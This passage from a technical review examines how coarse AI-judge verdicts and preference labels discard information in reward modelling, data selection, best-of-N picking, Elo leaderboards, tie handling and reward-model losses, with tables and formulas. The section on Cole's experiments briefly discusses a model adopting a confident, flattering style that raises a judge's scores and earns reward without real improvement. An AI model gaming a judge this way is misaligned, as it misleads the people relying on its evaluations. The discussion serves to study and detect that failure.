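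The quality gap inferred from a noisy judge's choices is also relative to the judge's noise. If a judge is very consistent about arithmetic and erratic about poetry, the same difference in quality will produce a higher win rate for arithmetic. A reward model trained on both will then learn a larger gap for arithmetic, although only the judge's consistency differed.

### What pass/fail verdicts cannot detect during training

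A cutoff can hide changes in a model as well as differences between responses. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, considers a model that trains on a judge's verdicts and asks which changes in its responses could never show up in those verdicts. The analysis treats each verdict as a latent score compared with a fixed cutoff, τ. A stretch multiplies every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive number, d:

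$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau)$$

Every score stays on the same side of the cutoff, so no verdict changes. The table shows the effect of a stretch of 1.5 on the earlier example, where the threshold for a 4 is 0.5.

| Response | Quality | Quality after the stretch | Verdict, before and after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2.15 | pass | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.85 | pass | 4 | 5 |
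| C | 0.6 | 0.65 | pass | 4 | 4 |
| D | −0.8 | −1.45 | fail | 2 | 2 |

The good responses have improved and the bad one has become worse, but the pass/fail verdicts are the same. The ratings change because B crosses the threshold for a 5.

If scores are normally distributed, a pass rate gives only one equation for two unknowns, the average and the standard deviation. A pass rate of 69% implies that the average is half a standard deviation above the cutoff, but this could mean 0.5 points above it with a standard deviation of 1, or 1 point above it with a standard deviation of 2. A second threshold distinguishes the two cases. If it is 1 point above the cutoff, 31% of scores exceed it in the first case and 50% in the second.

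Cole's theorem extends this to a judge that scores several criteria. If the scores are jointly normal, two sets of scores produce the same pattern of binary verdicts, including every combination across criteria, exactly when they differ only by a stretch on each criterion. Giving a criterion three grades fixes its scale, but the scale of any criterion that stays binary remains undetermined. Cole notes that statisticians have long known this about binary data. The paper adds an analysis of what it means when the verdicts are also the reward.

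The theorem requires both thresholds to stay fixed and the scores to stay normally distributed. Without normality, scores can move within a grade undetected. Adding grades would reveal some of these movements but never all of them.

It's debatable how dangerous an undetected stretch would be. Training on pass/fail verdicts doesn't directly encourage a stretch, because a stretch earns no extra reward. But it doesn't discourage one either, so a model's failures could become worse while its pass rate stayed the same.

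### Cole's experiments

To test the theory on realistic data, Cole trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems (MATH), science problems (SciBench) and medical conversations (HealthBench). A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded the responses 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria, or four for HealthBench. When the grades were made binary, both 0 and 0.5 counted as a fail. Grades of 0.5 made up about 17% of the ratings in the two domains Cole used to test stretches.

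Cole estimated the thresholds and the relationships between criteria from 8,192 early responses in each of those domains, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. This gave 14 tests, seven for MATH and seven for SciBench. In all of them, stretching left the distribution of binary verdicts exactly the same, as the theorem guarantees. With three grades, it changed the distribution by 0.023 to 0.115, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A statistical test on 1,024 responses would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

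That detection rate is an upper limit, because the test uses the exact distributions, which someone monitoring a real training run would have to estimate. The stretches were also artificial, so the experiment shows that three grades would reveal a stretch of this size, but not that training produces such stretches. Cole searched four times for a naturally occurring change that lowered accuracy without showing in the verdicts, and found none. In ten training runs that rewarded presentation and penalized sound reasoning, the verdicts departed from the pattern expected of ordinary improvement.

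The model fitted the data only roughly. It assumes that ordinary improvement changes one general ability, which affects all the criteria. On MATH, its predictions had an error of 0.119, compared with 0.322 for assuming no change and 0.013 for sampling noise alone. Results on SciBench were similar. On HealthBench, the model did worse than assuming no change (0.142 against 0.106), so Cole doesn't interpret its estimates there. The theorem also requires the thresholds to stay fixed, but they seemed to drift during training by far more than sampling noise would explain.

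Even continuous scores can't distinguish a real gain in ability from a confident, flattering style that raises the judge's score on every criterion by the same amount. Cole constructed two cases with identical probabilities for all 2,187 combinations of grades on MATH, although the models' predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Only outside evidence, such as correct answers or an independent judge, can separate cases like these. A flattering style also earns reward, which makes it more worrying than a stretch.

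Cole recommends asking the judge whether each criterion is fully, partially or not met, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the theorem's assumptions, a fourth or fifth grade does no more to address stretches, and it adds another threshold that must stay fixed. Those grades can still help tell individual responses apart, as the figures for four and five groups indicate. The advice also depends on judges applying the middle grade consistently, and in *ResearchRubrics* AI judges agreed less with people when partial credit was an option.

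### Trade-offs between prompts

Preference labels are also limited when training improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the developer's preferred model from data that only shows which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

Two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose a developer can choose between models M and N, which differ only in their answers to a medical question and a request for an advertising slogan. The numbers below are invented.

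| Prompt | Better answer | Value of the difference to a hospital | Value of the difference to an advertising agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | M | 10 | 1 |
| Slogan | N | 1 | 10 |

The hospital and the agency agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so their preference data is identical. Any method based on this data must select the same model for both. But the hospital should choose M and the agency should choose N, so its choice is wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the two buyers would always give the same labels. The data has no common unit for the differences between answers on separate prompts.

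The proof is valid, but its conditions limit what follows from it. It covers every preference a developer could have, so it shows that a method must sometimes fail, but not how often. It also requires a conflict between prompts, because if one available model gives the best answer to every prompt, preference labels are enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that conflicts are common, citing a DPO training run in which the loss rose on 27 of 100 validation examples while the average loss fell. Some of those increases could come from wrong labels or from lessons that didn't carry over to new prompts, rather than from conflicts between prompts.

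The theorem applies to comparisons within a prompt, not to all ordinal data. Whether the hospital would rather fix the medical answer or the slogan is also an ordinal question, and the answer settles this case. Economists can even derive numerical values from choices between gambles, a method the paper mentions for future work.

The proof also assumes that the labels contain no noise. If they were noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, a developer could infer the gaps by comparing the win rates on the two prompts. Whitfill and Slocum give two good reasons to doubt this would work in practice: most datasets compare each pair only once, and win rates measure how obvious a difference is, not how much it matters. For example, nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer an answer without dangerous medical advice, so the win rates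 would be about the same.

Keeping a judge's 1–5 scores doesn't solve the problem alone either. A judge might rate the two medical answers 5 and 3, and give the two slogans the same scores. Both margins are then 2, which doesn't reflect the hospital's priorities. Whitfill and Slocum say that such scales lack meaningful units. Margins can settle trade-offs only if a point represents the same amount of value on every prompt, or if the developer supplies weights for the prompts separately.

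### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one. Five workers gave more than 25,000 such values. One worker put a high value (6.34) on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, and a low value (0.13) on choosing between two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family". Workers reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than choosing a response.

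The amounts were hypothetical, and the researchers divided each worker's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable across workers. In a small check, the workers' answers agreed about 67% of the time. The researchers also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic. But the model's logistic curve describes random variation in repeated judgments of one pair, not how gaps vary across thousands of pairs.

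In the most direct test, workers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO, which used only the preferences. So ordinal data usually led to the right choice despite the theorem. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the measured difference may be somewhat too large.

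Another test used the same reward model to produce the labels and to run the final evaluation. A language model trained on the size of each reward difference earned an average reward 50% higher than one trained on its sign. This is close to a best case for keeping the size of the differences, because the labels had no error and measured exactly what the evaluation measured.

The gains were less uniform with the workers' real data. The two methods favored the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without). When the researchers weighted each pair by what the workers would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on amounts did worse, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%. This pattern fits the theory, since the amounts should focus training on avoiding mistakes where the workers would pay more, but the paper gives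 no margins of error.

### When direct comparisons beat ratings

The data processing inequality states that no calculation on a set of data can add information about the thing the data measures. Preferences can be computed from ratings, and those preferences can't contain more information than the ratings they came from. This might seem to imply that developers should always collect ratings and never comparisons.

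Shah and colleagues point out that this argument covers only preferences computed from ratings. When a person compares two items directly, the answer is a new measurement with its own errors. People don't necessarily compare things by scoring each one in their head and subtracting.

The researchers tested this with seven tasks on a crowdsourcing website. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare pairs of items or to give a number for each item. They then turned the numbers into comparisons. The first five tasks had correct answers. For the last two, the table shows how often the workers' answers disagreed.

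| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, comparisons computed from numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
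| Quality of advertising slogans | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and were faster in all seven. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, and the largest come from perceptual tasks such as judging circles and sounds. Comparisons had slightly more errors in the slogan task, which is the most like judging a chatbot's writing.

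Comparisons produced fewer errors, but each one still gives less detail than a number. To see which method worked better overall, the researchers used answers from five workers at a time to estimate the items' true values in three of the tasks. Comparisons gave clearly better estimates of distance, with an average squared error of 0.168 compared with 0.330, and somewhat better estimates of pitch. The two methods were about equal for spelling mistakes (0.358 and 0.350). Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

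According to Shah and colleagues, the error from rating responses separately and the error from comparing them directly shrink at the same rate as the number of judgments grows. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, and collecting more data doesn't change the answer. The two-group calculation shows that a win-or-loss label keeps 64% of the information in the perceived difference when two responses are nearly equal and errors are normally distributed. Direct comparison is then more accurate if its error variance is at least 36% lower than that of the difference between two ratings. For responses further apart, its error variance has to be lower still.

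Whether an AI judge is more accurate when comparing responses or scoring them separately can depend on the model. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests without reasoning, GPT-4o was more accurate when it picked the better response directly, while Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate when it scored each response separately.

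## Measured effects of coarse scores on selection and ranking

A preference label can leave out much of the detail in the ratings behind it. GPT-4 gave the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt 16 scores in total, and Tunstall and colleagues reduced these to one chosen and one rejected response to train Zephyr.

Tunstall and colleagues ignored both the margin between two responses and the reasons each scored well, so a 5 for helpfulness and a 2 for truthfulness counted the same as the reverse. They may also have labeled one of two tied responses as better. They describe the rejected response in one place as a random lower-scoring one, and in another as any of the remaining three, which could include a response with the same mean score as the chosen one.

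Cui and colleagues had used more of the data in their own reward model, training it on 340,025 of the roughly 384,000 possible UltraFeedback pairs. Their training loss took into account the difference between the two responses' mean scores. The missing pairs were probably mostly ties, since the loss requires one response in each pair to be preferred.

Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, still scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Coarse pairs were therefore enough to train a strong model for its time, but we can't tell how much keeping the margins would have helped without a version of Zephyr that did so.

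Developers were already simplifying human preferences this way before AI judges became common. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization, people used a nine-point scale to mark how confident they were that one summary was better, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on which summary they preferred. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI had people rank several answers to each prompt and dropped the ties. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of six model families, says the usual set-up contrasts preferred and rejected responses.

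### How many levels a scale provides

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested how the format of a judge's verdict affects the selection of training data. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B) each assessed 15,406 responses to 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts in five formats. In three of them, the judge saw one response at a time and accepted or rejected it, rated it from 1 to 5, or scored it from 0 to 100. In the "anchored" format, it compared each response with one fixed response to the same prompt. In the "tournament" format, it compared every pair of responses to a prompt once. The judges always gave their most likely verdict, without reasoning first.

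On the 0–100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and 75% to nearly 100% of its scores were multiples of five. Even these counts of distinct scores overstate how finely the judges scored, because a score given once counts as much as one given thousands of times. DeepSeek, for example, gave 70% of the responses one of four scores (85, 75, 45 or 65).

The researchers calculated how many equally common scores, or levels, would produce the rate of ties they observed. This number is 1/t, where t is the probability that two random responses get the same score. For DeepSeek's 0–100 scores, t was 0.143, which is equivalent to seven levels. Across the three judges, and including a second measure based on entropy, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 levels and the 1–5 scale to 3.3 to 4.4. The 0–100 scale therefore had two to three times the resolution of the 1–5 scale,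 although it has about twenty times as many points.

The table shows DeepSeek's results. The fourth column gives the share of prompts where the judge's top response was also one that GPT-4 had rated highest in UltraFeedback. Picking a response at random would match GPT-4 on 35.7% of prompts.

| Format | Equivalent levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top pick matches GPT-4's | Tau-b | Tau-a |
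|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2.0 | 78% | 50.5% | 0.548 | 0.222 |
| 1–5 | 4.2 | 60% | 58.2% | 0.527 | 0.344 |
| 0–100 | 7.0 | 45% | 60.7% | 0.515 | 0.384 |
| Anchored | 2.7 | 23% | 52.6% | 0.401 | 0.315 |
| Tournament | 13.8 | 5% | 54.4% | 0.336 | 0.304 |

With binary verdicts, each of the three judges had a tie for the top score in 77% to 78% of prompts, so chance decided most of the selections. DeepSeek's binary verdicts beat random picking by about 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for its 0–100 scores. The binary format therefore lost about 40% of DeepSeek's advantage over random picking.

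The format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie rates and the choice of judge for 0.4%. The format's effect is partly arithmetic, because two categories can't produce a tie rate below 50%. The judge mattered much more for the quality of the picks. In every format, Nemotron's top picks matched GPT-4's less often than the other judges' did. GPT-4's ratings are only a stand-in for human judgment, so a match doesn't prove that the pick was good.

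### Why Kendall's tau-b hides the ties

In the table's last two columns, the binary format has the highest tau-b and the lowest tau-a, although both are versions of Kendall's tau calculated from the same verdicts.

Gondara and colleagues explain this with three responses, a, b and c, whose correct order is a > b > c. A binary judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Of the three pairs, the judge orders two correctly (a over c, and b over c) and ties the third. The coefficients are

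$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n} \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n - n_J)(n - n_R)}}$$

Here C is the number of pairs in the correct order, D the number in the wrong order and n the total number of pairs. The judge ties $n_J$ of the pairs, and the reference ranking ties $n_R$. In the example, tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67, while tau-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. Tau-b is higher because it partly removes the judge's tie from the denominator. But a program that has to choose between a and b will pick the best response only half the time.

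Tau-a doesn't directly measure selection either. If another judge gives a, b and c scores of 90, 50 and 60, it gets two pairs right and one wrong. Both coefficients are then only 0.33, even though its top pick is always correct. Someone who uses a judge to pick the best response should therefore measure how often its top pick is right, breaking ties at random.

### What happened after training

The researchers then used DeepSeek's verdicts to select training data. For each format, they took the top response to each prompt, broke ties at random, and kept the best 10%, 25% or 50%. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the selected responses. For comparison, they trained models on random responses, on the longest ones and on the whole pool. Three runs of each condition produced 66 models. Four evaluation judges compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts with the responses that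 GPT-4 had rated highest.

Data selected by the judge generally produced better models than random data. When the researchers kept 50% of the data, selecting with 1–5 ratings raised the win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points over random selection, depending on which of four judges evaluated the models. But no rating format beat another under more than one of those four judges.

The study could easily have missed a difference that matters. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 3 to 5 points in win rate, and its 95% confidence intervals rule out only gaps larger than 6.4 to 11.3 points, depending on the judge. In the 50% condition, selecting by 1–5 ratings gained about 9 points over random selection and selecting by binary verdicts gained about 6, averaged across the four judges. If those estimates are right, the binary format lost a third of the benefit. It also did worse than the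 1–5 scale in all 12 combinations of evaluation judge and data size, but these aren't 12 independent results, because all four judges assessed the same models.

The formats may also have performed similarly because the choice of data had little effect. Models trained on a random 10% selection came within two points of models trained on all 15,406 responses. Different formats also selected largely different examples. On average, two formats' selections shared 2% of their combined examples at the smallest size and 15% at the largest, compared with roughly 1% and 7% for two random selections. Many different sets of examples seem to have been good enough for this small model.

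The experiment tested only imitation of selected responses. Its results may not apply to training on preference pairs, which also uses the rejected response.

### Picking one answer out of four

Coarse scores harm users more directly when a judge picks the answer they will see. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. For each prompt, GPT-5 scored three answers from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model on a scale of 0 to 100.

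In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. At least two answers tied for the top score in 99% of prompts, compared with 40% to 47% on the 0–100 scale in Gondara and colleagues' test. The two tests used different judges and different answers. Gondara and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose answers came from 17 models of very different quality, while Landesberg's came from a few similar models, so a scale may separate the answers in one set but not in another.

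The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, because for some prompts both sets of scores were lower for every answer. Those differences don't help to choose among four answers to one prompt. GPT-5's picks achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect picks would have made over random ones (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%), a percentage Landesberg calls the recovery.

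To find out whether GPT-5 could detect differences that its scores didn't show, Landesberg also had it compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. In 3,662 of them, GPT-5's scores were tied but the reference favored one answer. GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with scores far apart. Over all 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

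Comparing answers in pairs didn't always work better than scoring them separately when the judge had to choose among four. In one test, Landesberg tried four separate scores against all six possible pairwise comparisons. The comparisons lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1 mini (100 prompts) and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 (40 prompts), and they used more than twice as many tokens. In another test, an incomplete set of comparisons raised GPT-5's recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% on 3,741 prompts. The first test is small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21% on the main benchmark that the results must depend heavily on the set-up. A judge that will pick from four answers is therefore best tested on exactly that task.

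### Position bias in comparisons

Direct comparison avoids most ties, but it can introduce position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first or second. Gondara and colleagues measured this by running 500 of the anchored comparisons per judge in both orders. They converted the verdicts to numbers from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for a response and b is its bias towards the first position, the two verdicts are

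$$v_1 = q + b \qquad v_2 = -q + b$$

Moving the response to second place reverses the sign of the preference but not of the bias, so half the sum of the two verdicts gives the bias and half their difference gives the preference. For example, if a judge gives a response +1 (slightly better) when it comes first and 0 (a tie) when it comes second, the preference q and the bias b are both 0.5.

DeepSeek and Qwen had an average bias of 0.33 towards the second response, while Nemotron had a bias of 0.89 towards the first. When the judges compared a response with itself, DeepSeek and Qwen correctly returned a tie at least 95% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42% of the time.

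The bias also distorted the tournament, because whichever response came earlier in the dataset was always shown first. When a prompt had four responses, DeepSeek picked the last one listed 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron picked the first one listed 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected without bias. This explains at least part of why the tournament did poorly in the earlier table despite having the fewest ties. Running every comparison in both orders would cancel a constant bias but double the number of comparisons.

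Position bias damages a ranking less than the number of reversed verdicts suggests. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, with every pair presented in both orders. The table shows how often three of the judges picked the same text in both orders on the readability task. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in human ratings, and distant pairs are the quarter with the largest.

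| Judge | All pairs | Close pairs | Distant pairs | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

Gemma picked the same text in both orders in only 22% of pairs, and in the rest it always picked whichever text came first. Its ranking was still about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent in 78% of pairs. Counting a pair as a tie when the verdict changed with the order removed much of the harm, and the remaining comparisons were enough to build a reasonable ranking.

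Across both tasks, a judge's consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking, compared with 0.25 for close pairs. These figures come from only 12 results from six models, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same pattern. Under Bradley–Terry, either verdict is about equally likely when two texts are nearly equal, so reversals are expected and tend to average out over many comparisons. A reversal between two very different texts is much stronger evidence that the judge is wrong.

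This is less reassuring for someone picking the best of four similar answers. A ranking of 200 texts can be accurate overall despite errors between neighbors, because each text is also compared with many texts ranked far from it. With four similar answers, most of the comparisons may be close, and one reversed judgment can change the pick.

### Keeping score differences when ranking models

Leaderboards often rank models by Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry strengths rescaled so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. When an AI judge replaces human voters, the usual method records each comparison only as a win, a loss or a tie. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, tested the effect of keeping the score difference instead.

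The researchers used answers and human votes from Chatbot Arena for 55 models. Eight AI judges each assessed about 25,000 pairs of answers, scoring both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The researchers averaged the score differences over the criteria and over both orders of the answers, then compared the Elo ratings derived from each judge with those derived from human votes.

Recording only wins and losses usually put the models in roughly the right order but exaggerated the gaps between them. For example, suppose a judge scores one model's answers slightly higher on 80% of prompts. Counting each of these as a full win gives that model a lead of 241 Elo points. If people prefer it only 60% of the time because the answers are so close, its lead in human votes is 70 points.

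Kargi and Salinas replaced each win or loss with a probability, σ(βs), where s is the score difference and β controls how quickly the probability rises with that difference. They fitted β to human votes, leaving out all votes on the model whose rating they were estimating. The fitted values ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. With a β of 0.5, a difference of 0.4 points counts as a 55% chance of winning and a difference of 4 points as 88%, whereas the usual method would record both as certain wins.

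| Judge | Average Elo error, wins and losses | Average Elo error, score differences | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 | +0.003 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 | +0.003 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.9 | 24.5 | +0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 16.7 | +0.005 |
| Average of all eight judges | 45.9 | 17.9 | +0.003 |

The error fell by 39% to 73%, depending on the judge, while the order of the models hardly changed. The method also narrowed the prediction intervals for a new model's human Elo rating. With DeepSeek as the judge, the typical 90% interval shrank from 261 points to 78. Keeping the score differences therefore does little to improve the ranking of models but makes estimates of the gaps between them much more accurate.

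The size of a score difference was informative. When the judge and the human voter both picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time for the smallest differences and 85% for differences above 4 points. But some of the improvement may have come from fitting β to human votes. Shrinking all the win-or-loss gaps by a constant fitted to human votes might have removed much of the same error, because the main problem was exaggerated gaps. The fitted probabilities may also need updating for new data, and Kargi and Salinas report cases where Qwen judges failed on other collections of votes.

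### Dropping, splitting or modeling ties

Ties can occur when scores are coarse, when a judge contradicts itself after the order of the answers is swapped, or when it explicitly chooses "equal". An analyst can drop ties, count each as half a win for both sides, or use a statistical model that includes ties as an outcome. Suppose a judge compares answers from models A and B on 100 prompts, and A wins 50, B wins 20 and 30 are ties.

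If A wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 30, dropping the ties leaves it with 50 wins out of 70, or 71%. The Bradley–Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(50/20), or 0.92. Splitting the ties, so that each counts as half a win, gives A 65 wins out of 100 and a gap of ln(65/35), or 0.62. Chatbot Arena conventionally splits ties, and Kargi and Salinas did the same for their win-or-loss ratings.

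In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model with a threshold, t, for noticing a difference:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(g - t) \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-g - t)$$

Here g is the gap, and a tie has the remaining probability. A wins 50% of the time, so g − t is 0. B wins 20% of the time, so g + t is 1.39. Both g and t are therefore 0.69.

Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. It keeps the Bradley–Terry odds for the wins and losses, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

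$$\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = e^{g} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \nu\sqrt{P(A \text{ wins})\,P(B \text{ wins})}$$

The gap is again ln(50/20), or 0.92, and ν is 0.3/√(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.95.

| Method | Estimated gap | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 0.92 | 159 |
| Split ties | 0.62 | 108 |
| Rao and Kupper | 0.69 | 120 |
| Davidson | 0.92 | 159 |

For a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the ties. They differ when an analyst fits many pairs together with one value of ν. Suppose another pair has 5 wins, 2 losses and 93 ties. Dropping the ties still leaves 5 wins out of 7 (71%), so the gap is still 0.92. In Davidson's model, the many ties count as evidence that the two are close, which makes the gap smaller. Splitting the ties also gives a small gap, 0.06.

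Dropping ties makes more sense when the only question is which model is better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) drops them when calculating how many human votes a study needs, because a tie doesn't favor either model. If the better model wins a share p of the decisive votes, a study needs about 2.63/(p − 0.5)² decisive votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In the example of A and B, that is 57 decisive votes, or about 82 votes including ties. Lee also found that ties were most common between closely matched models, so dropping them removes the most data from the closest comparisons.

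Judges differ in how readily they declare a tie, so an analysis that combines several judges may need a separate tie setting for each. Cui and colleagues had people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet compare the same pairs of answers. On one set of prompts, people's majority verdict was a tie in 17.6% of pairs, against 8.8% for GPT-4 and 1.4% for Claude.

When answers tie for first place, a program that has to pick one can choose at random or collect more evidence. In a 500-prompt test, Landesberg averaged five GPT-5 scores per answer, which reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. But the share of correct picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the two leading answers when they were close was almost as accurate, at 51.0%, and needed 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

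## Reward-model losses that use the strength of a preference

When a rater marks one response as "significantly better" than another, or rates them 5 and 2, a developer can include the strength of the preference in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. There are several ways to do this, and they can produce quite different rewards from the same labels.

### The formulas

In the pairwise formulas below, g is the reward gap, meaning the reward of the response that the rater preferred minus the reward of the other one. The plain Bradley–Terry loss uses only the direction of the preference:

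$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\log \sigma(g)$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as the standard loss for reward models. It adds that developers usually train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

Meta's loss for Llama 2 subtracts a margin, m, from the gap:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(g - m)$$

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". *Llama 2* reports that a margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Meta nevertheless dropped the margin for Llama 3.

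Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the strength instead of changing the gap:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -w \log \sigma(g)$$

The weight w is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better", which is equivalent to including each "much better" pair in the data three times, each "better" pair twice and each "slightly better" pair once.

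A soft label replaces the certain win with a probability, p:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-g)$$

Afsharrad and colleagues, who trace this approach to Apple's language models, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example probabilities for four strengths.

The same researchers propose ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. It works like the graded response model, but the thresholds divide the gap between two responses rather than the quality of one. With ζ<sub>k</sub> as the threshold where label k begins, the model and its loss are

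$$P(\text{label } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - g) - \sigma(\zeta_k - g) \qquad L_{\text{ordered}} = -\log P(\text{label } k)$$

Training fits the thresholds together with the rewards, so nobody has to choose them. If the only labels are win, tie and loss, and the thresholds are symmetric, this is Rao and Kupper's model for ties.

Regression doesn't need pairs. It trains the reward r of each response to match that response's rating, s:

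$$L_{\text{regression}} = (r - s)^2$$

### One pair under each loss

The table compares the pairwise losses when the rater labeled the preferred response "significantly better" and the reward model gives it a reward 1 point higher than the other response. The slope is how much the loss falls for each extra point of gap between the two rewards, and it determines how strongly training widens that gap.

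| Loss | Loss at a gap of 1 | Slope at a gap of 1 | Slope at a gap of 4 | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.02 | none |
| Margin of 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 | none |
| Scaled by 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.05 | none |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 2.94 |
| Ordered logit, top threshold at 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 | none |

At a gap of 1, for example, the soft-label loss is 0.95 × 0.31 + 0.05 × 1.31, or 0.36, which is close to the plain loss of 0.31. At a gap of 4, however, the soft-label loss rises as the gap grows, so training narrows the gap.

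The margin and scaled losses have similar slopes at a gap of 1 but differ when the gap is large in either direction. If the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a gap of −3, the slope is 2.86 for the scaled loss and 1.00 for the margin loss. If it ranks the pair correctly, with a gap of 3, the slope is 0.14 for the scaled loss and 0.50 for the margin loss. Scaling therefore concentrates training on serious mistakes, while a margin keeps widening gaps that are already in the right direction.

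Wang and colleagues worry that the loss with a margin, which can be high even when the model ranks a pair correctly, could push the model away from correct predictions. This can't happen for a single pair, because the slope of the loss always favors a wider gap between the preferred response's reward and the other's. The margin could only do this harm indirectly, if widening the gap on easy pairs made the model worse on others.

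### Which losses have a target

For a single label, the plain, margin and scaled losses keep falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so none of them sets a target for the gap. With a margin of 3, for example, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 3 and continues to fall as the gap widens.

A soft label sets a target for the gap between the two responses' rewards, which is the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives the label's probability p. That gap is ln(p/(1−p)), or 2.94 for a label of 0.95 and 1.10 for a label of 0.75. Regression instead sets a target for each response's reward, so ratings of 5 and 2 give target rewards of 5 and 2, with a gap of 3.

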